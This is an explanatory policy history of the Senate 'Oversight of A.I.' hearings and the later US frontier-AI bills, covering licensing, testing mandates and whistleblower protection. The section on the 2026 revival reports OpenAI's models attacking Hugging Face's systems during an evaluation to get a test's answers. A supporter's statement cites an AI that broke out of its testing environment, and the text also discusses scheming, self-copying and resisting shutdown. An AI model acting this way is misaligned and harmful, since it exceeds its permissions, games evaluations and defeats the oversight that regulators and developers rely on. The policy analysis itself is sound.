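# The Legacy of Richard Blumenthal's Oversight of AI Hearings for US AI Policy

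## The hearings and what the witnesses asked for

The US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held a series of six hearings called "Oversight of A.I." between May 2023 and September 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The first hearing came less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over that first summer, the heads of two leading AI companies and some of the field's best-known researchers told senators that the government should regulate their work.

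The proposal that drew the most attention was licensing, which would require companies to get government permission to develop or release certain AI systems. The government could refuse or withdraw that permission. Supporters of licensing mostly meant it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Congress has not passed such a law. Judging whether the hearings had other effects is harder and first requires knowing what each witness asked for, because the witnesses agreed less than the headlines suggested.

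### What a hearing can do

A hearing lets senators question witnesses in public and under oath, and it leaves a printed record that anyone can quote later, but it doesn't make law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official transcript of the first hearing, records that Blumenthal swore in three witnesses and that senators questioned them in seven-minute rounds. It also includes further written questions from four senators to Sam Altman of OpenAI, and ten letters, memoranda and reports from outsiders.

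For any of this to become law, a member has to introduce a bill. A committee normally debates and amends it, then votes to send it to the full chamber. The Senate and the House must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber override a veto. Most bills fail. A hearing can help a bill only indirectly, by persuading other members, supplying ideas for the text, or getting a company to make a public commitment.

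| Date | Title, after "Oversight of A.I." | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2023 | Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) |
| July 25, 2023 | Principles for Regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (Mila, Université de Montréal), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) |
| September 12, 2023 | Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | William Dally (NVIDIA), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University), Brad Smith (Microsoft) |
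| January 10, 2024 | The Future of Journalism | Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) and others |
| April 16, 2024 | Election Deepfakes | Rijul Gupta, Ben Colman (Reality Defender) and others |
| September 17, 2024 | Insiders' Perspectives | Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders, David Evan Harris |

The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* describes the last of the six hearings as the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress. The first three dealt with regulation in general, and the next two with journalism and election deepfakes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: The Future of Journalism* (2024) lists the head of a magazine publisher among the witnesses, and TIME (2024) reported warnings at that hearing about local news, intellectual property and misinformation. At the deepfakes hearing, listed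 as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI: Election Deepfakes* (2024), Colman, whose company detects AI-generated media, urged lawmakers to treat deepfakes at least as seriously as the worst content that came before them, according to Courthouse News. Former employees of AI companies testified at the final hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives* (2024).

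Blumenthal and Hawley's hearings were among several that the Senate held on AI in 2023. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Future is Here* (2023), counted the July session as the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year, though only the second by this subcommittee. On the morning of the first hearing, another Senate committee was meeting on the use of AI in government. This overlap makes the subcommittee's influence harder to trace, because an idea that appeared in a bill a year later may have come from its hearings or from others.

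### May 2023: an agency, a licence, or neither

Blumenthal opened the first hearing by playing a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written, spoken in a clone of his voice made by software trained on his floor speeches. During the morning, senators of both parties repeatedly expressed regret that Congress had failed to act on social media in time.

In prepared remarks, Altman said the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. Altman was more definite under questioning. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, pointed out that nuclear power plants need a licence from a commission, and asked whether an agency should issue licences for AI and be able to take them away. Altman said yes to both.

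John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, then asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman's answer is the fullest version of the proposal in the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript:

- a new agency to license the development of models whose capabilities pass a set level, with the power to withdraw a licence and to enforce safety standards;
- safety standards built around dangerous capabilities, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers;
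- audits by independent experts, separate from both the company and the agency.

A licensing law must define who needs a licence, and Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked Altman where to draw the line. Altman replied that the easiest way would be a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which the rule would apply to a model. But the figure would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. Altman preferred to define the line by what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, or help create novel biological agents. This test is more sensible but harder to apply, because a regulator can calculate computation in advance but can learn what a model can do only by testing it once it exists. Altman wanted smaller companies, open-source developers and individual researchers to be exempt from the strict regime.

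When Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so vast a field, Altman said the scheme was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), the point at which AI matches human abilities across all kinds of tasks, and not for the models of 2023. His testimony made licensing famous, but the rule he asked for would have applied mainly to products that OpenAI had not yet built.

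Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's methods, wanted oversight to start earlier, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs before sale. A company planning to release a system to, say, 100 million people would have to make a safety case, showing outside scientists why the benefits outweighed the harms. An agency, preferably at Cabinet level, would keep monitoring products after release and could recall them. Marcus also warned of regulatory capture, where a regulator or rule comes to serve the companies it is meant to control. Rules that only large firms could afford to follow would keep small ones out while changing very little.

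Montgomery disagreed with both of them. IBM favoured "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk to people is greatest, rather than regulation of the technology itself. A company using AI in a high-risk setting would have to assess its effects and disclose them, and people would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency, Montgomery said, "I don't think so." When asked about licences, Montgomery said that some tools might "potentially" need one. But later that morning Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, asked whether Montgomery could imagine the need for a specialised monitoring agency, as there is for cars, and Montgomery said "absolutely".

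Hirono raised the best objection to the IBM approach. The same model that writes a joke can write a fraudulent election notice, so a rule that regulates uses has to cover an unlimited number of them. The objection holds for general-purpose systems, but it is much weaker for a bank's credit-scoring tool, which has one use and which, as Montgomery pointed out, discrimination law already covers.

Hawley also doubted the agency, but for a different reason. He thought agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they supervise. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. That raised the issue of Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. It was unclear whether the law covers text generated by a company's own model. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming its protection. Marcus accepted lawsuits as one tool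 among several but thought them slow, since a case can take a decade. By July, Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced a bill to deny AI companies the shield, and Blumenthal said they had done so "based on that feedback" from witnesses. Here, at least, a sponsor explicitly linked a bill to testimony, although Hawley had suggested the same idea himself at the May hearing.

### July 2023: tests, licences and recalls

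The second panel was more alarmed than the first. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024) shows that its three members asked for different things, though people often remember their requests as the same.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for three things in the opening statement: tighter security along the supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the servers that hold finished models; a testing and auditing regime; and public money for the science of measurement, without which the tests would mean little. Amodei said new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before any public release, with outside parties and government security experts running some of them. Amodei did not ask for licences in the statement. Amodei was "very agnostic" about a new agency and would have been content with wider powers for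 existing ones, as long as it happened fast.

Amodei's proposal is closer to licensing than it first appears. If a company may not release a model until it passes a test, and a public body decides what counts as passing, that body can refuse permission. But Amodei's test would have applied only at release, and he did not say in his spoken proposal who would decide whether a model had passed. Altman's licence would also have covered development, and the agency could have revoked it.

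Amodei saw a need for urgency because of the risk of biological weapons. Over the previous six months, Anthropic had worked with biosecurity specialists to study whether its models could help someone make one. Amodei explained that some of the necessary steps depend on knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and that this scarcity helps protect the public. The models of 2023 could already fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated to the systems expected in two to three years and saw a substantial risk that AI would supply all the missing pieces, enabling many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. When pressed for a date at the end of the hearing, Amodei named 2025 and 2026, with "some chance of 2024".

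That period is now almost over. The forecast was about what AI would make possible, so the absence of an attack would not refute it. Anthropic's own conduct suggests that the concern had grown by the middle of the period. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this. Its assessment falls short of Amodei's prediction but is much closer to it than the patchy help of 2023.

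Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, asked for licences for both people and organisations. Licence holders would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm, admit independent auditors, and keep systems with unacceptable risks off the market. Bengio also wanted a single agency, because no legislature could write in 2023 the rules it would need in 2026. He estimated that the right regulation might cut the chance of a "rogue AI", a system acting outside human control, by a factor of perhaps 100. He did not show how he reached that figure at the hearing, and it is best read as meaning a large reduction that would still leave some risk.

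Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, endorsed nearly everything that senators had discussed so far, including outside testing, licensing, a national agency and an international body. He also proposed four more rules. People would have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a machine. No algorithm would be allowed to decide to kill a human being. Systems would have a kill switch that must operate if they break into other computers or copy themselves. The government would force any system that breaks the rules off the market, whether for defaming a real person or for helping terrorists build a weapon.

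The recall was the most carefully argued of these. Russell cited estimates that some $10 billion a month was going into companies pursuing AGI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. He concluded that no public agency could match the industry's resources, so the companies would have to pay for safety themselves. He argued that a firm could go out of business if it had to withdraw its product until it could show that the fault would never recur, which would give it a strong reason to find out beforehand how its systems work. He said that the technical difficulty of doing so was "no excuse."

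Amodei agreed that the government would need to be able to recall models, since tests will sometimes pass a model that turns out to be unsafe. But his testimony also suggests that recalls would work only when a company runs the model on its own servers, where it can change the model or cut off a user. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, Amodei said, "It's entirely out of your hands." Only a check before release would work for such a model, and this is perhaps the best argument in the record for requiring one, as Amodei and Altman wanted.

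### September 2023: Microsoft joins in

By the third hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley had published an outline for legislation, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act ("the 2023 framework"), which put licensing first. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified in support of it. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Smith asks for an independent agency to license both advanced models and high-risk uses. He compared this to driving, saying that a company should need a licence to release such a model just as a person needs one to drive a car. Smith also said that licensing would not be enough by itself. He thought the Food and Drug Administration, for instance, should go on approving drugs and would have to learn to assess AI to do so.

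This endorsement was valuable but not wholly independent, because Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer. Hawley, citing press reports, had put Microsoft's stake at close to 49 percent. Both companies were asking for licences that they could expect to afford.

The other two witnesses disagreed about how far regulation should go. Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, accepted that high-risk sectors might need "enhanced licensing and certification requirements", but dismissed uncontrollable general intelligence as science fiction and doubted that rules in one country could hold back a technology that others were also building. Hartzog, a law professor, thought the usual proposals did too little, calling audits, assessments and certifications "half measures" that companies would turn into box-ticking. Hartzog wanted legal duties of loyalty and care, rules on how companies design their systems, and outright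 bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. Licensing determines who may build a system, but Hartzog complained that lawmakers had skipped the question of whether some systems should exist at all.

Kennedy said that most senators knew little about AI and were "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked deliberately designed. He thought small steps were more likely. Earlier that afternoon, Blumenthal had said he hoped for legislation by the end of the year.

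### How Blumenthal's view moved

The transcripts show the testimony having an effect only on the thinking of the chairman, Blumenthal. In May he read out a line that Altman had once written, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". This was an odd reading of the line, and Marcus remarked that employment was surely not Altman's worst fear. Altman replied that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". Blumenthal was also wary of creating a new agency that day. He said Congress could create ten, but the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

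Ten weeks later, Blumenthal opened the July hearing by speaking of "potentially even human extinction" and of machines that might resist being switched off. He said he had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency", which would make rules and fund research into countermeasures.

Blumenthal partly explained why his mind had changed. He said the testimony that the three July witnesses had submitted in advance reinforced the public's nightmares, and he praised it as objective and based on fact. But in the same speech he mentioned frightened constituents and other experts who had warned of an existential threat, so the witnesses' testimony does not fully account for the change. In September he was still describing mass unemployment as his nightmare, so the new worry had not replaced the old one. Of the three July witnesses, the one who ran a company was the least committed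 to creating a new agency, so on that point Blumenthal had moved towards Bengio and Russell, and towards what Altman had said in May.

### Did the testimony matter abroad?

Several witnesses wanted an international body as well as an American law. Marcus proposed a "global, international, and neutral" organization for AI safety, modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, and thought American influence over the supply of chips would give other countries a reason to join. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, suggested copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives governments a shared account of the science but does not regulate.

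Bengio's plan was the most detailed. Several highly secure laboratories, in different countries and under multilateral oversight, would research defences against rogue AI. The Group of Seven or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance could start the work, but basic safety rules would have to include China. Bengio wanted several laboratories partly because nobody yet knew which approach would work, and partly so that no country would have sole power over a superhuman machine, since even a democracy might not remain one.

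The hearings can be compared with three developments abroad. The first is the European Union's AI Act, where the record shows European influence on Washington. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, two years before the first hearing. In May 2023 Blumenthal said that Europe was ahead, and Montgomery presented the draft as a model. When Blumenthal introduced Russell in July, he said the professor's earlier publications and testimony had shaped the European effort. European negotiators did not settle the rules for general-purpose models until December 2023, so there was time for the Senate testimony to reach them, but the dates do not show that it did.

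The second is the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government announced it in early June, so the July testimony could not have caused it. The May hearing came three weeks before the announcement, but governments everywhere were reacting to ChatGPT at the time, and the timing alone does not show that the hearing led to the summit.

The third is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence that governments commissioned at Bletchley and that Bengio chairs. His role is weak evidence that the hearing influenced the report, because he had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, years before testifying and was already an obvious choice. The report's design is closest to the climate panel that Coons had in mind, but that idea was in wide circulation by then. The report summarises what researchers know about the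 risks, whereas the secure laboratories that Bengio described to the senators would have built the defences.

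## From the licensing framework to later federal bills

Blumenthal and Hawley published their one-page framework, which has five headings, in early September 2023, between the subcommittee's second and third hearings. The Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* records that he called it "a blueprint for a path forward to achieve legislation" at the September hearing. He said the three hearings up to then "have to be seen as a means to that end". Blumenthal himself therefore linked the framework to the hearings. Later bills are harder to connect to them, especially those by other members of Congress.

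### What the framework would have required

The licensing framework outlined by the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal came first. It would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have needed programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and might share enforcement with state attorneys general. It would also report on AI's economic effects, including on jobs. Strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff were intended to prevent the regulatory capture that Marcus and Hawley had both worried about in May.

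The framework was broader than the licensing of future systems that Altman had asked for, because it included GPT-4, which was already on the market. It also covered high-risk uses, which Altman had not proposed.

The other four parts covered more familiar ground:

- On legal accountability, the oversight body and injured people could both take companies to court over breaches of privacy, civil rights violations and other harms. Congress would clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI.
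- On national security, export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries.
- On transparency, developers would disclose essential facts about their models' training data, accuracy and safety, and providers would label deepfakes. The oversight body would run a public database of models and their failures.
- On consumers and children, people would have a right to human review of important decisions made with AI, and control over how AI systems use their personal data. There would be strict limits on generative AI involving children.

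The outline left the hardest decisions for later. It set no compute threshold or other test for what counted as "sophisticated". It did not specify whether a company would need a licence before training a model or only before releasing it, or what the penalty would be for operating without one. It also used "register" and "license" almost interchangeably and did not state the grounds on which the body could refuse a company. That is a serious gap, because a register that accepts everyone who files the right forms is much weaker than a licence. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that licensing AI companies would first require defining the safety, responsibility and harms they had to address.

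CSET also cited news reports that a bill based on the framework was coming, but Blumenthal and Hawley never introduced the framework as a bill. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. The senators instead introduced separate bills that took up parts of the framework.

### Section 230 and the attempt to pass a bill

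Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill covering the legal accountability part of the framework. They introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on June 14, 2023, four weeks after the first hearing and almost three months before the framework. The bill would have made clear that Section 230 immunity does not cover AI-generated work, as Axios reported in *First look* (2023). Of the bills discussed here, it has the strongest link to the hearings, because Blumenthal credited the witnesses' feedback.

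The bill's wording was broad. According to Tech Policy Press's summary, a company would lose its protection if the conduct behind a lawsuit involved the use or provision of generative AI. That clearly covers a chatbot that invents a crime and attributes it to a real person. It might also cover a social network that used generative AI only to translate or sort a user's post, and critics had a reasonable complaint about that. A coalition wrote to Senate leaders that the bill "would threaten freedom of expression, content moderation, and innovation", as Akin Gump reported in *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). The opposition was more than companies protecting themselves, since the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation signed the letter alongside Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group.

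On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which needs no vote but fails if any senator objects. He argued that AI companies should be liable "like any other company", according to *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2023). Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected. *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (Washington Examiner, 2023) reports that Cruz agreed Section 230 was too broad but wanted to reform it rather than rescind it. He also warned that heavy-handed regulation could stifle innovation, and noted that no committee had considered the bill.

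The hearings had done little to advance the bill procedurally. The subcommittee had questioned nine witnesses about AI by then, but no committee had debated, amended or voted on the bill. It expired with that Congress in January 2025. By September 2025 Blumenthal himself thought the idea might not be enough. At a hearing on chatbot harms before a different Judiciary subcommittee, he called for testing before deployment and a duty of care towards children, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025).

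The senators introduced the GUARD Act, which is meant to protect children from chatbots, a month later. The bill fits the framework's call for strict limits on AI involving children, but the chatbot hearing more likely prompted it. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) still listed the bill among the senators' proposals.

They had introduced another bill, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, in July 2025. It would let people sue companies that use their personal data or copyrighted work to train AI without consent. The framework had called for control over personal data, and publishers had complained about the use of their work at the subcommittee's journalism hearing in January 2024. The overlap in sponsors and subject suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Neither bill has become law.

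### How the Risk Evaluation Act would work

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025, is the bill closest to the framework's first part. It covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. Altman had expected any such threshold to need updating. Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

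A covered developer would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. When asked, it would also have to hand over whatever the program needed, which could include:

- the system's code and the data used to train it;
- its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to run a copy;
- the software that runs the model, and details of its design and training.

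The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. It would offer standardised, classified tests to estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition includes loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming" (a system deceiving the people who run it), and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Red teams, experts who play the attacker, would try to get past a model's safeguards with techniques at least as strong as those expected in the real world. Independent outsiders would also run assessments where feasible. Each developer would then get a formal report on the risks found. Red teams can check whether a model resists being switched off, but it is hard to see how they would measure the erosion of labour markets.

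No one could deploy a covered system without complying. Deployment means giving anyone outside the company access to the system, including by publishing the model for download. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no maximum.

The bill would also require the Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment, based on the test results, and to update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and could suggest a new agency. The program would also draw up options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including nationalisation. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

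### Is it licensing?

The bill requires a developer to take part in testing and hand over what the department requests, but it sets no pass mark and gives no official the power to refuse deployment. A model could do badly in every test and still go on sale, as long as its developer had cooperated. When the bill came out, Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* overstated its requirements, describing it as prohibiting deployment until a model met the required safety criteria.

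The department might still be able to delay a release. The bill does not define when a developer has finished participating, so if the tests took six months, the department could argue that the developer had not yet complied, and a court would probably have to decide. But a power to delay that depends on an undefined term is much weaker than a licence, which would add a standard that the model or its developer has to meet, an official who can refuse permission, and a way to withdraw permission after release. Under this bill, all three would have to wait for the Secretary's plan and for Congress to turn that plan into another law.

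There is a decent argument for requiring testing before licensing. The 2023 hearings had not settled the threshold for licensing, and a few years of mandatory testing would give Congress evidence for writing a standard. But if the tests revealed something alarming in the meantime, the department could only report it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, published a largely favourable analysis. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the rule of disclosure before deployment, but objects that companies would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. However, the department could arguably request information once a company takes steps to start a training run, because the company then counts as a covered developer. The criticism is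 right about the ban, which applies only to release outside the company.

In Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, the sponsors' statements are about national security, civil liberties and labour, and the mention of the 2023 framework comes from Axios rather than the sponsors. The senators who led the hearings also sponsored the bill, and it resembles Amodei's proposal that government security experts help test new models. These links are weaker evidence of the hearings' influence than Blumenthal's own explanation of the Section 230 bill.

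### The revival in September 2026

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no action after that referral. Then AI systems began breaking into other organisations' computers. Semafor reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to a test of their hacking skills. AI companies later disclosed several more incidents, some involving government websites.

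In September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on the Risk Evaluation Act. They wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do to the country's cyber infrastructure (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they added. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had added to the pressure a week earlier by going public with their own fears.

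The incidents make a good case for outside testing, but they also show the gap that MIRI had found. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own evaluation. A ban on deployment would not have prevented the attack, which could happen without the models being released.

Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents on September 30, as chairman of a Homeland Security subcommittee. Blumenthal used it to urge support for the Risk Evaluation Act, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). One witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended requiring evaluations during development and internal use, which would cover cases like the Hugging Face attack. Altman, the main witness in May 2023, declined to attend, and OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

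Hawley spent more of his effort on a different bill, which he introduced with Chris Murphy, Blumenthal's fellow Democrat from Connecticut, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply criminal hacking penalties to both. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that criminal law might be of limited use because it often requires proof of intent. He preferred strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even without proof that it was careless. Three years after the first hearing, Hawley was still pushing lawsuits harder than any other approach. The other Republicans mostly talked about competing with China.

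### The House proposals

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. It also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its duties grow with a company's size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the tiers:

- Every developer of a frontier model would publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when deploying it, and report serious safety incidents to the government.
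- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to assess continuously whether they were controlling catastrophic risk well enough.

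Licensing reappears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), but it applies to the organisations that verify AI models. A new Commerce Department official would license these organisations, which would have to prove their independence from the AI industry and could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled. They would test whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is close to the safety case that Marcus proposed in May 2023, though the idea was not unique to him.

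Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer itself would need no permission. But if the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. In one respect this goes further than the Risk Evaluation Act, since an order could stop a model that had never left the company. Licensing requires an applicant to show that its product is safe enough, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the government would have to justify its order if the company challenged it.

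Under this bill, most violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day, which is the minimum fine in the Senate bill. Defying an emergency order would carry fines of up to $10 million a day.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor from Virginia, pressed for a committee session on the bill in September and for new language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

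The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and outside checks, with emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The bill differs most clearly from the July version of the FRONTIER Act on preemption, meaning federal law overriding state law on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, while Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

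| Element of the 2023 framework | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for developers | No, but the Energy Secretary must recommend licensing requirements | No, only for verification organisations | None announced |
| Independent oversight body | Energy Department | Commerce Department and private verifiers | Government oversight and outside reviewers |
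| Incident reporting | No separate duty | Yes | Yes |
| Public disclosure | Little, since testing is classified | Safety frameworks, model reports and redacted audits | Yes, details to come |
| Role for state attorneys general | None | They can receive reports and seek penalties | None announced |

The framework's ideas about audits, incident reporting and disclosure recur in the House proposals, but the sponsors give other reasons for their bills. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) traces the bill to a broader House project, the Great American AI Act. In the July release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a supporter cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Jacobs and Beyer also cited recent incidents, and Beyer added warnings from experts.

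President Biden's executive order on AI had already used the shared compute threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, so the threshold is not a sign of borrowing from Hawley and Blumenthal either. The FRONTIER Act's wording is closer to California's 2025 frontier AI law, whose definition of catastrophic risk it follows almost word for word, including the thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

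## Company insiders, whistleblower protection and state laws

Rules on testing and incident reporting do little good if nobody outside a company can tell when it ignores them. At its last AI hearing, on September 17, 2024, the subcommittee heard from company insiders, who are best placed to know. Hawley said the executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have a financial interest in their rosy predictions, while this panel did not have "quite the vested interest".

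Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) gives the four witnesses' backgrounds. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at CSET, served on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit from 2021 to 2023. William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on a team that studied how to understand and control AI systems, and resigned in February 2024. Margaret Mitchell, formerly a researcher at Microsoft and Google, helped invent model cards, which document what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. David Evan Harris worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta.

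### Security, deadlines and careers

Saunders made the most specific allegation, that for long periods flaws in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other employees bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said OpenAI was reluctant to adopt security measures that might slow its researchers down.

He described a similar problem with testing. The company would promise customers a release date, which then determined how much safety work was possible. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years, a period that ends in September 2027. The dangers he named included AI systems carrying out cyberattacks on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's models carried out such an attack on Hugging Face, on a much smaller scale than he feared. Mitchell was working there when she testified.

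Toner gave two examples of commercial pressure. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to approve releases, but in the board's early days Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without its approval. OpenAI later launched its GPT-4o voice assistant the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it, and people inside OpenAI worried that the company had not fully kept its safety commitments. The second example is weaker evidence, since Toner had left OpenAI's own board by then.

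Hawley read out Altman's earlier assurance to the subcommittee that OpenAI tested its systems extensively and brought in outside experts, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said the company's work could accurately be described that way, but that the description left open how much testing was enough and who decided. This criticism is more useful than an accusation of lying would have been, because a company that writes its own safety promises can keep all of them and still do too little.

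Mitchell and Harris explained why safety staff tend to lose internal arguments. Companies promote people for what they launch, and an employee who prevents a disaster can't prove that it would have happened. Mitchell said such staff therefore stay in junior positions and are usually "left out of the room" when the company makes important decisions. Harris said both safety teams he had worked on at Meta no longer existed. Saunders said the same of his team at OpenAI.

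Blumenthal still listed licensing among the principles of the 2023 framework, but only Harris argued for it at any length. When Kennedy asked what good a licence would do, Harris compared it to those in law and medicine, where people who violate their profession's code can no longer practise. Toner's six proposals included transparency rules, outside audits and clearer liability, but not licensing. Saunders wanted independent testing before and after release. Toner, Saunders and Mitchell all asked for better protection for whistleblowers.

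### Dangers that break no law

Saunders told the senators that OpenAI had given every departing employee an agreement not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, refused to sign in 2024 and risked losing nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

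Banning such agreements would solve only part of the problem. Toner pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and that few laws governed AI development. An employee who thought a model was dangerous would have to guess, for instance, whether the concern was close enough to securities fraud for the financial regulator's protections to apply. Blumenthal added that a failure to build safety features into a product might be unethical and harmful without being illegal. Saunders wanted the law to protect reports of a suspected risk to society, even if the company had broken no rule.

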